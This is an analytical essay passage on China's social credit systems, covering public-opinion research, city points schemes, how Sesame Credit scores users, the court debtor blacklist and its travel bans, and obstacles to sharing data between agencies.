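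Fear may also have affected the answers. Kostka acknowledges that people in an authoritarian country may hold back criticism, but points out that half of her respondents strongly approved and that her 15 interviews gave a similar picture. Neither point rules out fear, because a frightened person can tick "strongly approve" as easily as "somewhat approve" and be just as careful in an interview.

An experiment in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) provides better evidence on whether fear explains public approval. Among 750 students at three universities, one group read how the authorities could use social credit for political repression, and another read how it helped to maintain social order, for example by punishing a drunk driver. Support fell significantly among the students who read about repression. If students had approved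 out of fear, reading about repression should have made them more likely to express support. Many people apparently supported the system because they did not know the authorities could use it this way. Xu, Kostka and Cao attribute this partly to propaganda and censorship, and partly to digital repression itself, which targets particular people and is hard for others to see.

The students came from elite universities and took part in 2019, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, so the result may not hold for older or more cautious people. Still, other research also suggests that approval depends on what people think they are approving. China Data Lab's *How Chinese Citizens See Social Credit*, which surveyed 1,173 urban adults online in early 2020, found that people accepted some kinds of surveillance and punishment more readily than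 others. A more recent experiment, announced in the University of Rhode Island's *PSC Professors examine public support for China's social credit system* (2026), found that support varied with the behaviour officials monitor and how the media present the system.

Reporters who visited the same places formed different impressions. Mistreanu saw drivers in Rongcheng stop for pedestrians, which she had not seen in any other Chinese city, and one driver told her that people first did this to protect their points and then got used to it. A resident of the First Morning Light neighbourhood praised the system and said she trusted the government. A young shopkeeper there, whose shop was opposite a noticeboard about the scores, told the South China Morning Post that they were for retired people with nothing much to do. Few people on the streets of central Rongcheng had heard of their score. A penalty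 cannot deter people who do not know it exists, so any effect on behaviour was probably concentrated among public employees and people who needed a certificate for a loan.

Participation is just as uneven. *Moral Digital Governance on the Ground* (2026) analyses 135 interviews and 2,362,201 records of residents taking part in a points programme in a northern city that the researchers call Longshan. Most residents took part only occasionally and had low scores. High scores reflected connections to the people running the programme at least as much as good conduct. The highest scores went to *dama*, middle-aged and older women with free time and good connections. Some street cleaners and maintenance workers also had plenty of time and had taken part repeatedly, but their scores were close to zero, mainly because they lacked those connections.

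### Recording without prediction

On paper, a points system meets the first requirement, since every adult in the city automatically has a file. In practice, the files contain official penalties, volunteer work and what neighbours chose to report. Some cities exclude neighbours' reports. In Xiamen and Fuzhou, according to Digital Asia Hub, the scores use only government data, and what people buy or post online has no effect.

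Points systems have also come to cover less behaviour. Rongcheng's rules once listed 570 reasons to deduct points from a resident and 150 reasons to add them. After the central government told cities not to punish people for low scores, Rongcheng cut these to 70 and 49 in 2021 and let residents opt out of being scored. Kuo explains that borrowers no longer lose points for missing a loan payment unless they also defy a court or another authority that has ordered repayment. MERICS describes the same trend nationally, with cities ending pilots that went beyond legal duties or making them voluntary. Low scores can still keep people out of some jobs. Kuo found job advertisements from 2022 and 2023 in which Rongcheng required teachers and community workers to have a rating of at least B.

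The third requirement, detecting disloyalty that people keep to themselves, would take some kind of inference. Most of the systems only count:

score = 1,000 + points for listed good acts − points for listed bad acts

This sum does not estimate what a person believes or will do next. Commercial scores such as Sesame Credit do use statistics to predict behaviour, and a few cities have tried more elaborate methods than counting. Suzhou worked with Alibaba's financial affiliate on a score that draws on 243 items of information. Kuo reports that the score uses the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people compare factors in pairs to decide how much weight to give each one. The weights therefore come from human judgement and not from data on how residents later behaved. Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, found that some cities claim to run highly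 complex models that assess people in real time. They worked from public documents, so they could not establish whether the models do what the cities claim.

One advantage of a points table over a predictive system is that people are not accused of thoughts they may not have. The table is also easy to satisfy. If 1 per cent of Meritown's million residents secretly opposed the government, those 10,000 people would all keep their 1,000 points and their A as long as they obeyed the traffic laws, paid their debts and never sent a petition. They could score higher than their loyal neighbours by volunteering.

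## How Sesame Credit works and why it stayed separate

Sesame Credit is the only well-known score in China calculated with a statistical model rather than a table of points. Ant Financial, the Alibaba affiliate now called Ant Group, launched it in January 2015 for people whom banks found hard to assess. Kuo notes that the central bank's register covered 857 million people at the end of 2014, but only about 350 million of them had a credit record. Alibaba had data on more than 300 million registered users. Ant Financial's chief data scientist argued that people who had never had a bank loan might still pay their utility bills on time and keep the same phone number for years.

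### What goes in and what comes out

The score runs from 350 to 950, and a higher number means a lower estimated chance of default. Ant Financial published five categories of data when it launched the score. Kuo gives a more detailed list with a weight for each category.

| Category | Ant Financial's description | Kuo's weight | Examples from Kuo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | Debts, and payment of credit cards and utility bills | 35% | Past defaults, length of credit history |
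| Behaviour and preference | Websites visited, types of product bought | 25% | Spending on baby products, games and travel |
| Fulfilment capacity | Alipay balance, use of financial products | 20% | Houses, cars, investments |
| Personal characteristics | Home address, phone number, accuracy of details | 15% | Employer, number of phone numbers used |
| Interpersonal relationships | Friends' online characteristics, contact with them | 5% | Stability of social network, "credit environment index" |

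The weights are only a rough guide. Kuo took the detailed list from a third-party website, and Sesame's own site shows users a pentagon without percentages. Ant Financial also said the weights vary from person to person. According to Kuo, the model starts from 10,000 variables, grouped into 70 factors, and the company keeps the exact formula secret.

Even the broad categories are unclear. Citizen Lab's *Cashless Society, Cached Data* (2017) cites a Chinese news report that describes "behavioural preferences" as things like paying bills on time, which is much narrower than Ant Financial's own description. Citizen Lab was more troubled by "concepts of stability", a term company representatives had used without defining it. Kuo's list suggests a fairly mundane meaning, since it includes how long a person has kept the same delivery address and phone number.

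Many people believe that buying nappies raises the score and buying video games lowers it. The company encouraged this belief when its technology director suggested as much in a magazine interview. But Hu Tao, Sesame's general manager, said that in the model, people who both showed a sense of family responsibility and donated often to charity were less likely to default, though neither trait predicted repayment by itself. If Hu was right, nappies have no fixed value in points, so a Sesame user cannot look up what a purchase will earn the way a resident of Meritown can for ten hours of volunteering.

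Ant Financial said that a user's friends count toward the user's Sesame score. The company did not say whether a friend's score was one of the "online characteristics" it used, so the common idea that a friend with a bad score lowers one's own is an inference. The "credit environment index" may measure something similar, but Kuo does not define it.

Chen and Grossklags (2020), in *An Analysis of the Current State of the Consumer Credit Reporting System*, looked for the privacy policies of 13 Chinese credit scoring companies and found usable documents for nine. They infer that people who refuse to be scored may still enter the system through friends and relatives who accept. But Sesame's policy states that the company does not collect online chats or views expressed on social media. If that is true, a friend's political posts cannot affect the score. Chen and Grossklags could not check whether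 the companies follow their stated policies.

A good score mostly brings convenience. At launch, Ant Financial promised car rental without a deposit and hotel stays without advance payment, and it was testing the score on a dating site. Later, patients in Shanghai with 650 points could pay at the end of treatment instead of at each stage. Kuo reports that the score also set credit limits on Ant's own consumer loans, and that 700 points could replace some of the documents for a Singapore visa. Some advertised benefits may never have existed. Ant announced a similar visa arrangement for Luxembourg, but Kuo found no sign that it went into operation.

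The score still works this way. TechWeb's *芝麻分650分可免押金订阅乐道L90* (2026), a news item from November, reports that users with 650 or more points can subscribe to a new electric car without a deposit. 亿邦动力网's *芝麻信用权益升级，800分可免费升房领霸王餐* (2026) reports that since October 2025 Sesame has also run a programme that gives users with more than 800 points benefits including free hotel room upgrades and free meals. People with low scores have to pay the deposit and miss the other benefits, which is far less serious than the penalties that durable control requires.

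### From payments to a probability

Sesame has named some of its methods, among them logistic regression, a standard technique in credit scoring. The lender begins with past customers and records whether each one repaid. A computer then finds the weights that make those known outcomes most probable. For a new customer, the model multiplies each feature (x) by its weight (b), adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

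z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose that z starts at −2, rises by 1.2 for each missed payment and falls by 0.2 for each year at the same address. These weights are invented, since Sesame's are secret. A customer with no missed payments and five years at one address has a z of −3, which gives a 5 per cent chance of default. A customer who has missed one payment and just moved house has a z of −0.8, which gives a 31 per cent chance.

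The company can then convert z into a more familiar kind of score. With the formula 600 − 50z, the first customer gets 750 points and the second gets 640. If the threshold for avoiding a deposit is 650, the second customer falls just short and has to pay one. To account for a combination like the one Hu described, the calculation of z would need an extra term that multiplies two features.

The calculation does not measure loyalty to the Party because repayment is the only outcome in the training data. As with city points, a secret opponent who pays every bill scores the same as a supporter with the same finances and habits. Some political activists might score badly, for instance because they keep changing phone numbers to avoid the police, but the score cannot distinguish them from debtors hiding from creditors or migrant workers who change numbers when they move between provinces.

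Some researchers have described commercial scores as a measure of loyalty to the company's services. Chen and Grossklags consider this description too narrow because lenders and public services were still the main users of the scores they studied.

The score cannot be used to look for disloyalty, but the purchase and payment data behind it could be. A government would have to train a model on a list of people it knew to be disloyal instead of on repayment outcomes. That list would include only people who had shown their disloyalty by something they said or did. The model would find others who shop and pay like known dissidents, but nobody has shown that silent opponents shop and pay that way. People who hide their opposition (preference falsification) would be the most useful examples, but they would be missing from the training data. A government that wanted to try would still need Alibaba's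 records much more than it would need Sesame's three-digit score.

### Eight companies and no licence

In January 2015 the central bank chose eight companies, including Sesame Credit and Tencent Credit, to prepare personal credit reporting services within six months. More than two years later, none had a licence. In April 2017 Wan Cunzhi, head of the bank's credit information bureau, said their preparations were far below regulatory standards (Caixin, *Guinea-Pig Firms Slow to Help China Create Credit-Reporting System*, 2017).

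Wan complained that each company had tried to build a closed loop out of its own business. Alibaba could see what people bought on its platforms but not everything they owed elsewhere, so two companies might judge the same customer very differently. He also saw a conflict of interest, because each scoring company belonged to a larger group. Alibaba and its affiliates sold goods, lent money and scored customers, and could have increased sales and lending by scoring generously. Finally, the companies did not fully understand the rules on collecting credit information, which could lead to errors in their reports.

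Caixin's *In Depth*, an article about the spread of social credit scores, says that the central bank dropped the pilot over concerns about accuracy and misuse of the reports. Chen and Grossklags add that Wan cited the public's growing demand for privacy. None of these objections concerned giving the state too much power. The bank acted like a financial regulator that did not trust the product. The NDRC, however, later endorsed some companies that the bank had turned down.

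The central bank's solution was a joint company called Baihang Credit, which received the first personal credit licence in February 2018. Yicai Global's *China Gives Green Light to First Government-Led Personal Credit Scoring Firm* reports that an industry association held 36 per cent and the eight companies held 8 per cent each. The central bank had set up the association, so the state had more influence than any one company, and no technology company could control Baihang alone. Kuo writes that the bank intended this structure to make the owners share information.

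BIIA, reposting a Caixin article, reports that Sesame and Tencent had not been giving Baihang their data, and Hu said in 2019 that Sesame and Baihang exchanged technical knowledge but no data. By sharing its data, Sesame would have given its main advantage to seven competitors in return for an 8 per cent stake. Baihang also had trouble with the data it did receive, much of which came from online lenders with poor records. *New Credit Bureau Finds Good Data Is Hard to Come By* (Shen, 2019) reports that Baihang was still testing the quality of its data a year after it opened.

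Sesame withdrew from lending in the same period. *Sesame (Zhima) Score* (Liu and Xu, 2019) reports that Ant announced it had stopped offering the score for financial uses because of central bank regulation. Central bank rules in force since January 2022 define credit reporting as a service for financial and similar activities, and companies need a licence to provide it. Although the central bank had wanted credit scores to serve finance, its intervention pushed Sesame, the best-known score, further into everyday consumption, leaving it with rental deposits and "enjoy first, pay later" shopping.

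Ant's lending business now uses other models. 财经网's *蚂蚁消金最新ESG报告* (2026), an article based on a company report, describes an AI system that gives borrowers more than 120 changing labels, such as their stage of life and spending preferences. In the company's example, the system immediately raised a delivery rider's credit limit so that he could buy an electric bike for work. These labels are closer than the Sesame score to the inferences a surveillance state would want, because the system infers personal circumstances that borrowers have not stated. However, no event confirms a guess about someone's opinion of the Party in the way that a purchase can confirm that they needed a bike.

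State ownership of the licensed companies has grown since Baihang was licensed. By July 2025 two more companies had licences, and state-owned enterprises held over half of one of them, Qiantang Credit, which Ant backs. A fourth was being set up in Shanghai, with state firms expected to hold at least 70 per cent. Caixin's *Shanghai SOE to Lead New Personal Credit Reporting Firm* (2025) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, declined to invest, partly for fear of worsening its troubles in the United States. The Shanghai company will probably rely on public government data, so a technology company cannot stop it by withholding its own records.

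### What the state gives and what it can take

The best-documented link between Sesame and the state is the court blacklist. Under an agreement with the Supreme People's Court, Sesame and its partner platforms stopped listed debtors from buying plane tickets, taking out loans or booking expensive hotels. Kuo reports 130,000 such restrictions in the first five months, and more than 5,300 debtors who paid up. About 1,500 of them had avoided paying for three or four years, which suggests that the restrictions had some effect, though others might have paid anyway. The court gave the company a list of names to enforce and did not need anybody's score or shopping history.

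Ant also signed an agreement with the NDRC on joint rewards and punishments. Chen and Grossklags found that Baidu, the search company, helped build and maintain the official Credit China website, through which users could request scores from ten commercial companies, including Sesame. MERICS's statement that the government kept private technology companies out of developing the official system is therefore too strong as a description of the technical work, though linking to a private score is very different from using it to decide who gets punished.

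Mondato's *Sesame Credit* quotes Hu as saying that Sesame gives no scores or underlying data to anyone, including the government, without the user's consent. But the privacy policy that Chen and Grossklags collected in November 2019 allowed Sesame to disclose data without consent for public security or public health, or when the law or a government body required it. The policy is the better guide to what Sesame would do if the police asked for data, because it lists exceptions that Hu's statement omits.

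Under the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, companies have to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data to investigate crimes or protect national security. The agencies must first get approval, but this comes from within the state. Chen and Grossklags pointed out in 2020 that Chinese privacy rules restricted companies much more than they restricted the government.

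It is harder to establish how much data the state actually takes. Chen and Grossklags believe that the exceptions in the privacy policies imply a direct flow of data from companies to the government, but a clause that permits disclosure does not show how often it happens. The *Sesame Credit* page on LittleSis, a wiki about corporate connections, lists Sesame among the companies that share data with the NDRC but does not specify what they share. The page also reports that someone close to Ant denied the company took part in Suzhou's city score, although Kuo describes the score as a joint project.

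One large transfer of data from Ant to the government is well documented. In November 2020 regulators halted Ant's $37 billion share sale and then made the company restructure. In September 2021 Huabei, Ant's main consumer credit product, joined the central bank's credit register. The government had tried for years to get the technology companies to share data through Baihang, without success, but it obtained Huabei's loan histories once it regulated Ant as a lender. The Sesame score was not part of the transfer and stayed with Ant.

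The refusal to license Sesame is therefore good evidence that the state did not want to judge citizens by a private company's score, but weak evidence that it cannot obtain private data. The central bank routinely receives Huabei loan records, which mainly show who borrows and repays. In the durable-control scenario, purchases, addresses and social connections would be more useful for finding opponents. The evidence shows that the state can demand such data in particular cases, but not that government databases have a permanent link to it. Alibaba already holds these records in digital form for hundreds of millions of people, whether or not they have signed up for a score, so a government that decided to collect them all would not need to gather the information by hand.

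## How the court blacklist punishes debtors

Chinese courts can keep a debtor off planes and high-speed trains throughout the country, using the public blacklist and a separate order called a consumption restriction. By comparison, a user with a low Sesame score has to pay a deposit, and most residents with a low score in a city points system lose little more than a discount. The blacklist and the consumption restriction are the parts of social credit most directly relevant to the fourth requirement of durable control, reliable punishment on a large scale.

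### From a judgment to a listing

Each case begins when someone wins in court but does not receive what the court ordered. Suppose a court orders a builder to pay a supplier 200,000 yuan, about $29,000. He misses the deadline, and the supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment. The court sends the builder a notice, which must include a warning about the blacklist, and he must report what he owns.

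Judges can check a debtor's finances without relying on his word. In *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2026*, a guide for creditors, Hallahan, Rasmussen and Kwok (2026) describe a Supreme People's Court database that shows judges a person's accounts at about 3,900 banks and other financial institutions, along with bank card transactions. A 2014 joint opinion from the court and the banking regulator had already encouraged banks to answer such searches automatically and in batches, and to let courts freeze and withdraw money online.

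An unpaid debt alone does not justify blacklisting the builder. Under the Supreme People's Court's rules on the blacklist (2017), a court needs one of six grounds. The main one is that the debtor can pay and refuses. The others concern misconduct:

- obstructing enforcement with forged evidence, violence or threats
- hiding or transferring property, or bringing sham lawsuits
- breaking the duty to report property
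- ignoring a consumption restriction
- backing out of a settlement with the creditor for no good reason

A court may not blacklist a child. It also may not blacklist someone for refusing to pay if that person has put up enough security or the court has already frozen enough property to cover the debt.

If the supplier applies to have the builder listed, the court has 15 days to decide. It can also list him without an application. The decision must be in writing, give reasons and be issued under the authority of the court's president. It takes effect the day it is made, so the builder may be on the list before he receives it. Courts make more than two million listings a year, so their presidents are unlikely to study each one closely.

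### What the blacklist adds to a spending ban

The threshold for a consumption restriction is much lower than for a listing. A court can impose one on any debtor who misses the payment deadline, whether or not the debtor has acted in bad faith. According to *7 Tips on China's High-level Consumption Restrictions* (2018), published by the Chinese law website China Justice Observer, the measure is meant to press the debtor to pay and to keep the debtor from spending money that should go to the creditor. The order covers flights, high-speed rail and luxury goods. Hallahan and colleagues add property, financial products and school fees to the list.

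A court must restrict the spending of everyone it blacklists, but it can also restrict people who are not on the blacklist, so someone who cannot buy a plane ticket may not be blacklisted.

Blacklisting also makes the debtor's case public. The website entry gives the debtor's name, sex, age and partly hidden identity number, what the court ordered, how much of the order the debtor has carried out, and the debtor's misconduct. Courts can also publish names in newspapers, on television and on courthouse noticeboards. They notify government departments, banks and industry associations, which can then turn the debtor down for contracts, permits, subsidies or loans. If the debtor works for the state, the court informs the employer.

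Officials call these consequences joint punishment. When the Party and the government expanded them in 2016, the state news agency Xinhua counted 37 measures in 11 classes (*最大限度惩戒"老赖"*, 2016). Government bodies were not to hire blacklisted debtors as civil servants, and a listing would be considered in decisions about promoting officials and admitting new Party members.

According to the 2024 national list of punishments, other agencies blacklist suppliers who cheat in government procurement, employers who fail to pay migrant workers, and men who refuse military service.

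### At the ticket counter

The travel ban works because the airlines and the railway take part. In March 2014, eight bodies, including the aviation regulator and the national railway company, agreed in a memorandum to punish debtors jointly. The agreement covers blacklisted debtors and others under a consumption restriction. If the debtor is a company, it also covers the company's legal representative, its senior managers and anyone directly responsible for the unpaid debt. The Supreme People's Court passes the names on to agencies and companies. According to China Justice Observer, the court's most important task in running the list is to do this promptly and to recruit more agencies and companies to receive the names.

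The builder has to give his identity number to book a flight. The booking system matches it to the blacklist and blocks the sale. According to China Justice Observer's *Scam Alert*, travel agents have reported seeing an on-screen message that a passenger is under restriction. Airline staff don't consider whether the builder deserves the penalty and don't need to know what he did.

People therefore make the first decisions and computers carry them out. A judge has to rule against the builder, and a court has to decide to put him on the list. Software can then search his accounts and block him from buying a ticket. People become involved again if he needs a court to lift the restriction temporarily for urgent travel, or if he wants to come off the list.

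The court must delete a debtor's entry within three working days after he pays or completes a settlement, or after it approves a written request from the creditor. It must also remove a debtor who appears to have no assets, once it has closed the enforcement case, searched for property at least twice without finding any, and received no useful leads. Trial rules on Suzhou's municipal credit website set a six-month interval between those searches. They also let some debtors apply for removal, such as full-time students who got into trouble with campus loans.

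Debtors can stay on the blacklist even after they pay. A court that lists a debtor for misconduct, such as hiding assets, does so for two years, and it can add one to three more for serious violence or repeated misconduct. The court does not have to delete these debtors' entries when they pay, although it may choose to remove them early.

### Listings since 2013

By May 2018 courts had added 10.59 million people and companies to the list, according to China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018). The bans had prevented 11.22 million flights and 4.27 million rail journeys, and had kept more than 220,000 people from serving as company executives or legal representatives.

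The most familiar figures are running totals up to the end of March 2019, so they are now more than seven years old. The South China Morning Post's *China's credit system stops the sale of over 26 million plane and train tickets* reports 13.49 million people classified as untrustworthy, 20.47 million refusals of plane tickets and 5.71 million refusals of high-speed train tickets. That averages about two refusals per person, but someone who tried to book five flights would be counted five times, and others may never have tried to book.

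More recent figures show how many listings courts add and remove each year. The 2024 figures come from Huanqiu's *严格区分失信、失能被执行人 最高法发布典型案例* (2025), a news report on the top court's work, and the 2025 figures come from Xi Danni's *最高法:保持对失信行为高压态势 去年追究拒不执行判决、裁定罪4461人* (2026). The 2023 figures are calculated from the percentage changes in Huanqiu's report.

| Year | Listings added | Listings removed through credit repair |
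|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 3.21 million | about 2.08 million |
| 2024 | 2.457 million | 2.821 million |
| 2025 | 2.340 million | 2.670 million |

These figures all count listings, and one debtor can have several. The number of people on the list fell in 2024 for the first time in a decade, according to China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025). It fell by another 5.2 per cent in 2025, according to Supreme People's Court president Zhang Jun's March 2026 report to the national legislature. The decline has since slowed. The court's *最高人民法院公布2026年前三季度司法审判工作主要数据* (2026) puts the number of newly listed people in the first nine months of 2026 just 1 per cent below the same period of 2025.

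New listings fell even though courts completed 10.5 million enforcement cases in 2025, nearly 16 per cent more than the year before. Courts added about 22 listings for every 100 of these cases, down from about 27 in 2024. They have become more selective because the top court has told them to separate debtors who refuse to pay from those who cannot. They also give some debtors a grace period before listing them, as MERICS reports they did during the pandemic. Zhang describes a food company in Anhui whose creditor sought enforcement. The court arranged a settlement that let the company keep trading, and the company repaid nine million yuan on time.

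Fewer blacklistings do not necessarily mean that more people can fly. Hallahan and colleagues describe people under consumption restrictions as having too few assets to pay, and courts are now supposed to keep such people off the blacklist. These debtors may avoid public shaming but still be barred from buying plane tickets.

### Whether debtors pay

The Supreme People's Court considers the blacklist a great success. According to Xi Danni, 18.85 million debtors have met their obligations under pressure from it. In May 2018 the court's figure was 2.46 million, less than a quarter of the names added by then. Part of the increase may come from a broader definition. According to Huanqiu, a recent version of the total includes debtors who only reached a settlement with their creditor, and it counts pressure from consumption restrictions as well as the blacklist.

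Neither total shows how many of these people would have paid anyway. Courts are supposed to list debtors who have money, and such people are more likely to pay eventually than people who have none. But they have already ignored a judgment, so they may be unusually stubborn. To isolate the list's effect, researchers would have to compare similar debtors whom courts did and did not list, for example where two courts applied the rules differently.

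The list may also frighten people who are never on it into obeying judgments without waiting for enforcement. Zhang reports that the share of civil judgments obeyed voluntarily rose by 2.7 percentage points in 2025. But courts were adding fewer names that year, so the threat of listing may not explain the rise.

In the first nine months of 2026, courts used account searches, travel bans and public shaming but recovered only about 49 per cent of the money owed and fully enforced about 40 per cent of cases, according to the Supreme People's Court. Many debtors have nothing to collect, so these figures do not measure how many people defy the courts.

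Some debtors have money and keep living well. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) describes a man named Gu in Chongchuan district, Jiangsu province. While under a consumption restriction, Gu bought plane and high-speed rail tickets and made 25 trips abroad, including to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. He went to expensive massage parlours and sent money to video game streamers, spending 300,000 yuan in all. The court had frozen his bank account, so he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to the payment app WeChat. He made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each, so at least a million yuan passed through accounts that a search under his name would not have found.

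Cao does not explain how Gu got the tickets. Gu may have booked with a passport, which has a different number from an identity card. He repeatedly got past the check, which is the step in the process that depends least on human judgement.

The courts eventually convicted Gu, but prosecution is rare. They convicted 4,461 people in 2025 for refusing to comply with rulings, about one for every 520 listings added that year. One of those convicted had persuaded a court to lift his restriction temporarily by claiming he needed medical treatment, then gone abroad to gamble. Courts can also detain debtors without a criminal conviction, and they used to do this much more often. China Daily reports 155,000 detentions in 2017.

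Cao reports that courts now work with more than ten agencies, including the police, the central bank and the aviation regulator, to find debtors and their property. In 2025 they set up a single online platform to improve their searches. To catch someone like Gu early, though, the system would have to link a debtor to his relatives and detect that their accounts were paying his living expenses.

Corruption can be another way out. Zhang reports that in 2025 investigators caught 1,004 court staff abusing their powers over trials and enforcement. He does not say how many had helped debtors, but an official who can delay a search or approve a temporary exemption could do so for a bribe.

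### Mistaken listings

Someone wrongly listed can ask the court to correct the mistake. Under the 2017 rules, the court has 15 days to consider the request. If it refuses, the person has 10 days to appeal to a higher court, which has another 15 days to decide. The restrictions remain in force throughout, so they could be unable to fly for about 40 days even if both courts meet their deadlines.

The size of the recent decline in new listings suggests that courts often listed people by mistake. Since at least 2017, a court that lists someone for not paying has had to find that the person can pay. Yet when the top court pressed judges to apply that requirement in 2024, new listings fell by about 750,000 that year. Grace periods and earlier repayment may account for some of the drop. But if much of it came from judges starting to check whether debtors had any money, courts had been punishing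 hundreds of thousands of people a year who could not pay. Xi Danni also reports the top court's admission that irregular enforcement occurs from time to time and is fairly serious in some areas, which the court blames on the number of cases and a shortage of staff.

Errors can also arise after the names leave the court. China Justice Observer heard from three people, from the Netherlands, Australia and the Philippines, who could not fly to or through China because they were supposedly under a consumption restriction. None had ever had a legal dispute in the country. The site's editor, Li Xinzhu, telephoned the Supreme People's Court, whose staff found none of the three names in their system. A Chinese airline's local office had told one passenger about the restriction, but the airline's head office had no record of it. Li suspected fraud but could not confirm it. The passengers could not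 check for themselves because the court's website can be searched only by Chinese name and identity number.

### Political and collateral use

The journalist Liu Hu became the best-known case abroad after foreign media reported on him in 2018. He had lost a defamation suit over things he had published, the court did not accept that he had complied with its judgment, and he then found that he could not buy a plane ticket. He could be blacklisted because the list covers any obligation in a judgment, which can include an apology as well as a payment. Officials who want to punish a critic can use defamation law to obtain a judgment and the ordinary enforcement process to blacklist the critic. The statistics count such critics together with everyone else who has disobeyed a court.

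During the dispute over teaching in Mandarin, officials in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who kept their children at home. A court could not properly have listed those parents, because they had disobeyed no judgment. The officials must have meant another agency's blacklist, or were threatening something the court's rules did not allow. Either way, a parent who did not know the rules would have had reason to take the threat seriously. Other agencies have used blacklists against ordinary disobedience. MERICS found that during the pandemic several cities blacklisted people who evaded quarantine, refused temperature checks or hid that they had been in a badly affected area.

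Children have suffered for their parents' debts. A consumption restriction can stop a debtor from paying expensive school fees, on the reasoning that the money belongs to the creditor. But MERICS reports that some public schools also refused places to the children of blacklisted debtors. This did not help recover any money, and the court's rules forbid blacklisting minors.

Such cases appear to be rare compared with the more than two million listings a year, most of which follow disputes over money. Nobody can give a reliable number, because cases like Liu's are hard to pick out from ordinary judgments and people who give in to the threat of blacklisting are never listed.

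### Automatic punishment with a human trigger

The blacklist meets the fourth requirement better than any other part of social credit. A debtor listed by a court in one province ordinarily cannot buy a plane ticket in any other province, and no local official has to approve the penalty. But the penalty is mostly an inconvenience, at least for people who can take slower trains and do not need a loan or a government job. Gu's 25 trips show that a determined person with helpful relatives can avoid much of it.

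The greater difference from the durable-control scenario is how a person gets onto the list. Somebody has to win a case and ask for enforcement, and a court has to decide that the loser is acting in bad faith. This process does not identify opponents of the government, and it would be a slow way to punish millions of them. But the ticket ban could work without these steps. A booking system that blocks sales to listed identity numbers would also block them if the numbers came from a police list of suspected dissidents.

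## Why the records have not been joined

When a court sends an airline a debtor's identity number, the airline does not see his tax file, traffic fines or insurance payments. Data integration, the second requirement of durable control, would let agencies use one another's records on him. China's leaders have wanted this since at least 2014, when the State Council called for shared credit records covering the whole of society, but they have achieved only part of it.

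The records have not been joined because of technical, bureaucratic, and legal or political limits. The technical limits are that agencies fail to upload records, keep them in incompatible formats or define the same term differently. The bureaucratic limits arise because agencies answer to different superiors and have little to gain from sharing. The legal and political limits are restrictions that the central government imposed deliberately, partly because lawyers and the public objected. Better software can fix the technical problems, but it does not make a police chief hand over files, and a ruler could abolish the legal restrictions without it.

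### From one agency's file to another's

Suppose the transport authorities blacklist a haulage firm for overloading its lorries. Before a tax official can find out, someone has to enter the listing, the transport ministry has to send it to the central credit database, and the database has to attach it to the right firm. The tax official then has to look it up and understand what it means.

The part of joining records that works best is attaching them to the right person or firm. People already had identity numbers, and the government gave companies their own codes. According to Trivium China's *China's Corporate Social Credit System* (2020), nearly all of the country's 38.5 million registered enterprises had a code by the end of 2019, but about 23 million of the 82 million registered sole traders did not.

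Many records never reached the central database. Trivium China compared the credit records in ten agencies' own databases with those in the central database and found large differences between agencies.

| Agency | Share of its blacklist records in the central files |
|---|---|
| Customs and tax administrations | 89% |
| Ministry of Transport | about 25% |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | about 20% |
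| Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development | none |

For the other agencies, the figure ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. MERICS cites this study when it says that agencies effectively share only 10 to 25 per cent of the records on various sector blacklists. That range fits the weaker databases but not the tax and customs lists, which were nearly complete.

The gaps compound when an official needs records from several agencies. Suppose a firm is on three blacklists, and each agency passes on a quarter of its listings at random. The chance that the central file shows all three is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6 per cent. If each agency passed on 89 per cent, the chance would be about 70 per cent. The better databases might satisfy an official checking for a single offence, but someone trying to judge a person's whole life from them would often be missing some of the records.

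In a notice that accompanied the 2019 catalogue of credit data, the central authorities admitted that important records were missing and that others arrived late. The figures have probably improved since Trivium China made its comparison in 2020, but that was already six years after the State Council ordered agencies to share data.

Cities varied just as much. By the end of 2018, Shanghai had a database that drew on 88 local government bodies and held 11.3 million records on enterprises. Many small cities had not yet built the basic means of collecting data. MERICS found that some of the government's model cities used the official data portal, while others occasionally uploaded spreadsheets, sometimes as news items or as images that an ordinary database cannot search.

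Even a complete set of records would be hard to combine, because the same label covers different conduct in different places. Under trial rules in the city of Ningbo, a firm could be put on the environmental blacklist for failing to correct a fault after media criticism, or for any violation that the environmental department "believes" should count. MERICS found no such provisions in other localities' documents. An official elsewhere who saw only the word "blacklisted" could not tell whether the firm had caused serious pollution or had failed to correct a fault after media criticism.

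Some of these failures may not be technical. In 2020, the market regulator's national website for company records contained only the regulator's own data. Trivium China could not tell whether the regulator was behind schedule or was quarrelling with other agencies over sharing data. Only people inside the bureaucracy can say which, because the missing data looks the same in either case.

### Agencies that keep their data

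*Hobbling Big Brother* (Tsai, Wang and Lin, 2021), a study of a coastal city it calls City Z, reports officials' explanations of why the records have not been joined. The government had chosen City Z as a model for social credit, so the researchers expected its system to be one of the most advanced in the country. They interviewed 23 people between September and November 2020, including six officials working on the programme.

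City Z had the technology to share data between agencies. Its online platform opened at the end of 2017, and by November 2020 some 667 government units had uploaded 1.26 billion items to it. But the city could not order some of the most important agencies to contribute, because the courts, the tax office, customs and the central bank's branch answer to superiors in the province or in Beijing. To get their data, the city first had to negotiate with the higher office and then submit a request.

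The police answer to the city government but still withheld data from the platform. When the city's statistics bureau carried out a census, it found no police data there because the police were unwilling to upload it. Tsai and colleagues report that this happened often and that city leaders had to step in personally to get data uploaded.

The office in charge of social credit had little power to make other agencies share their records. It was part of the city's branch of the NDRC, the planning ministry, and had too few staff for its duties and no authority over agencies that answered to the province or Beijing. The situation is similar nationally. The NDRC shares the lead with the central bank, under the State Council, and many of the 47 institutions involved run their own platforms.

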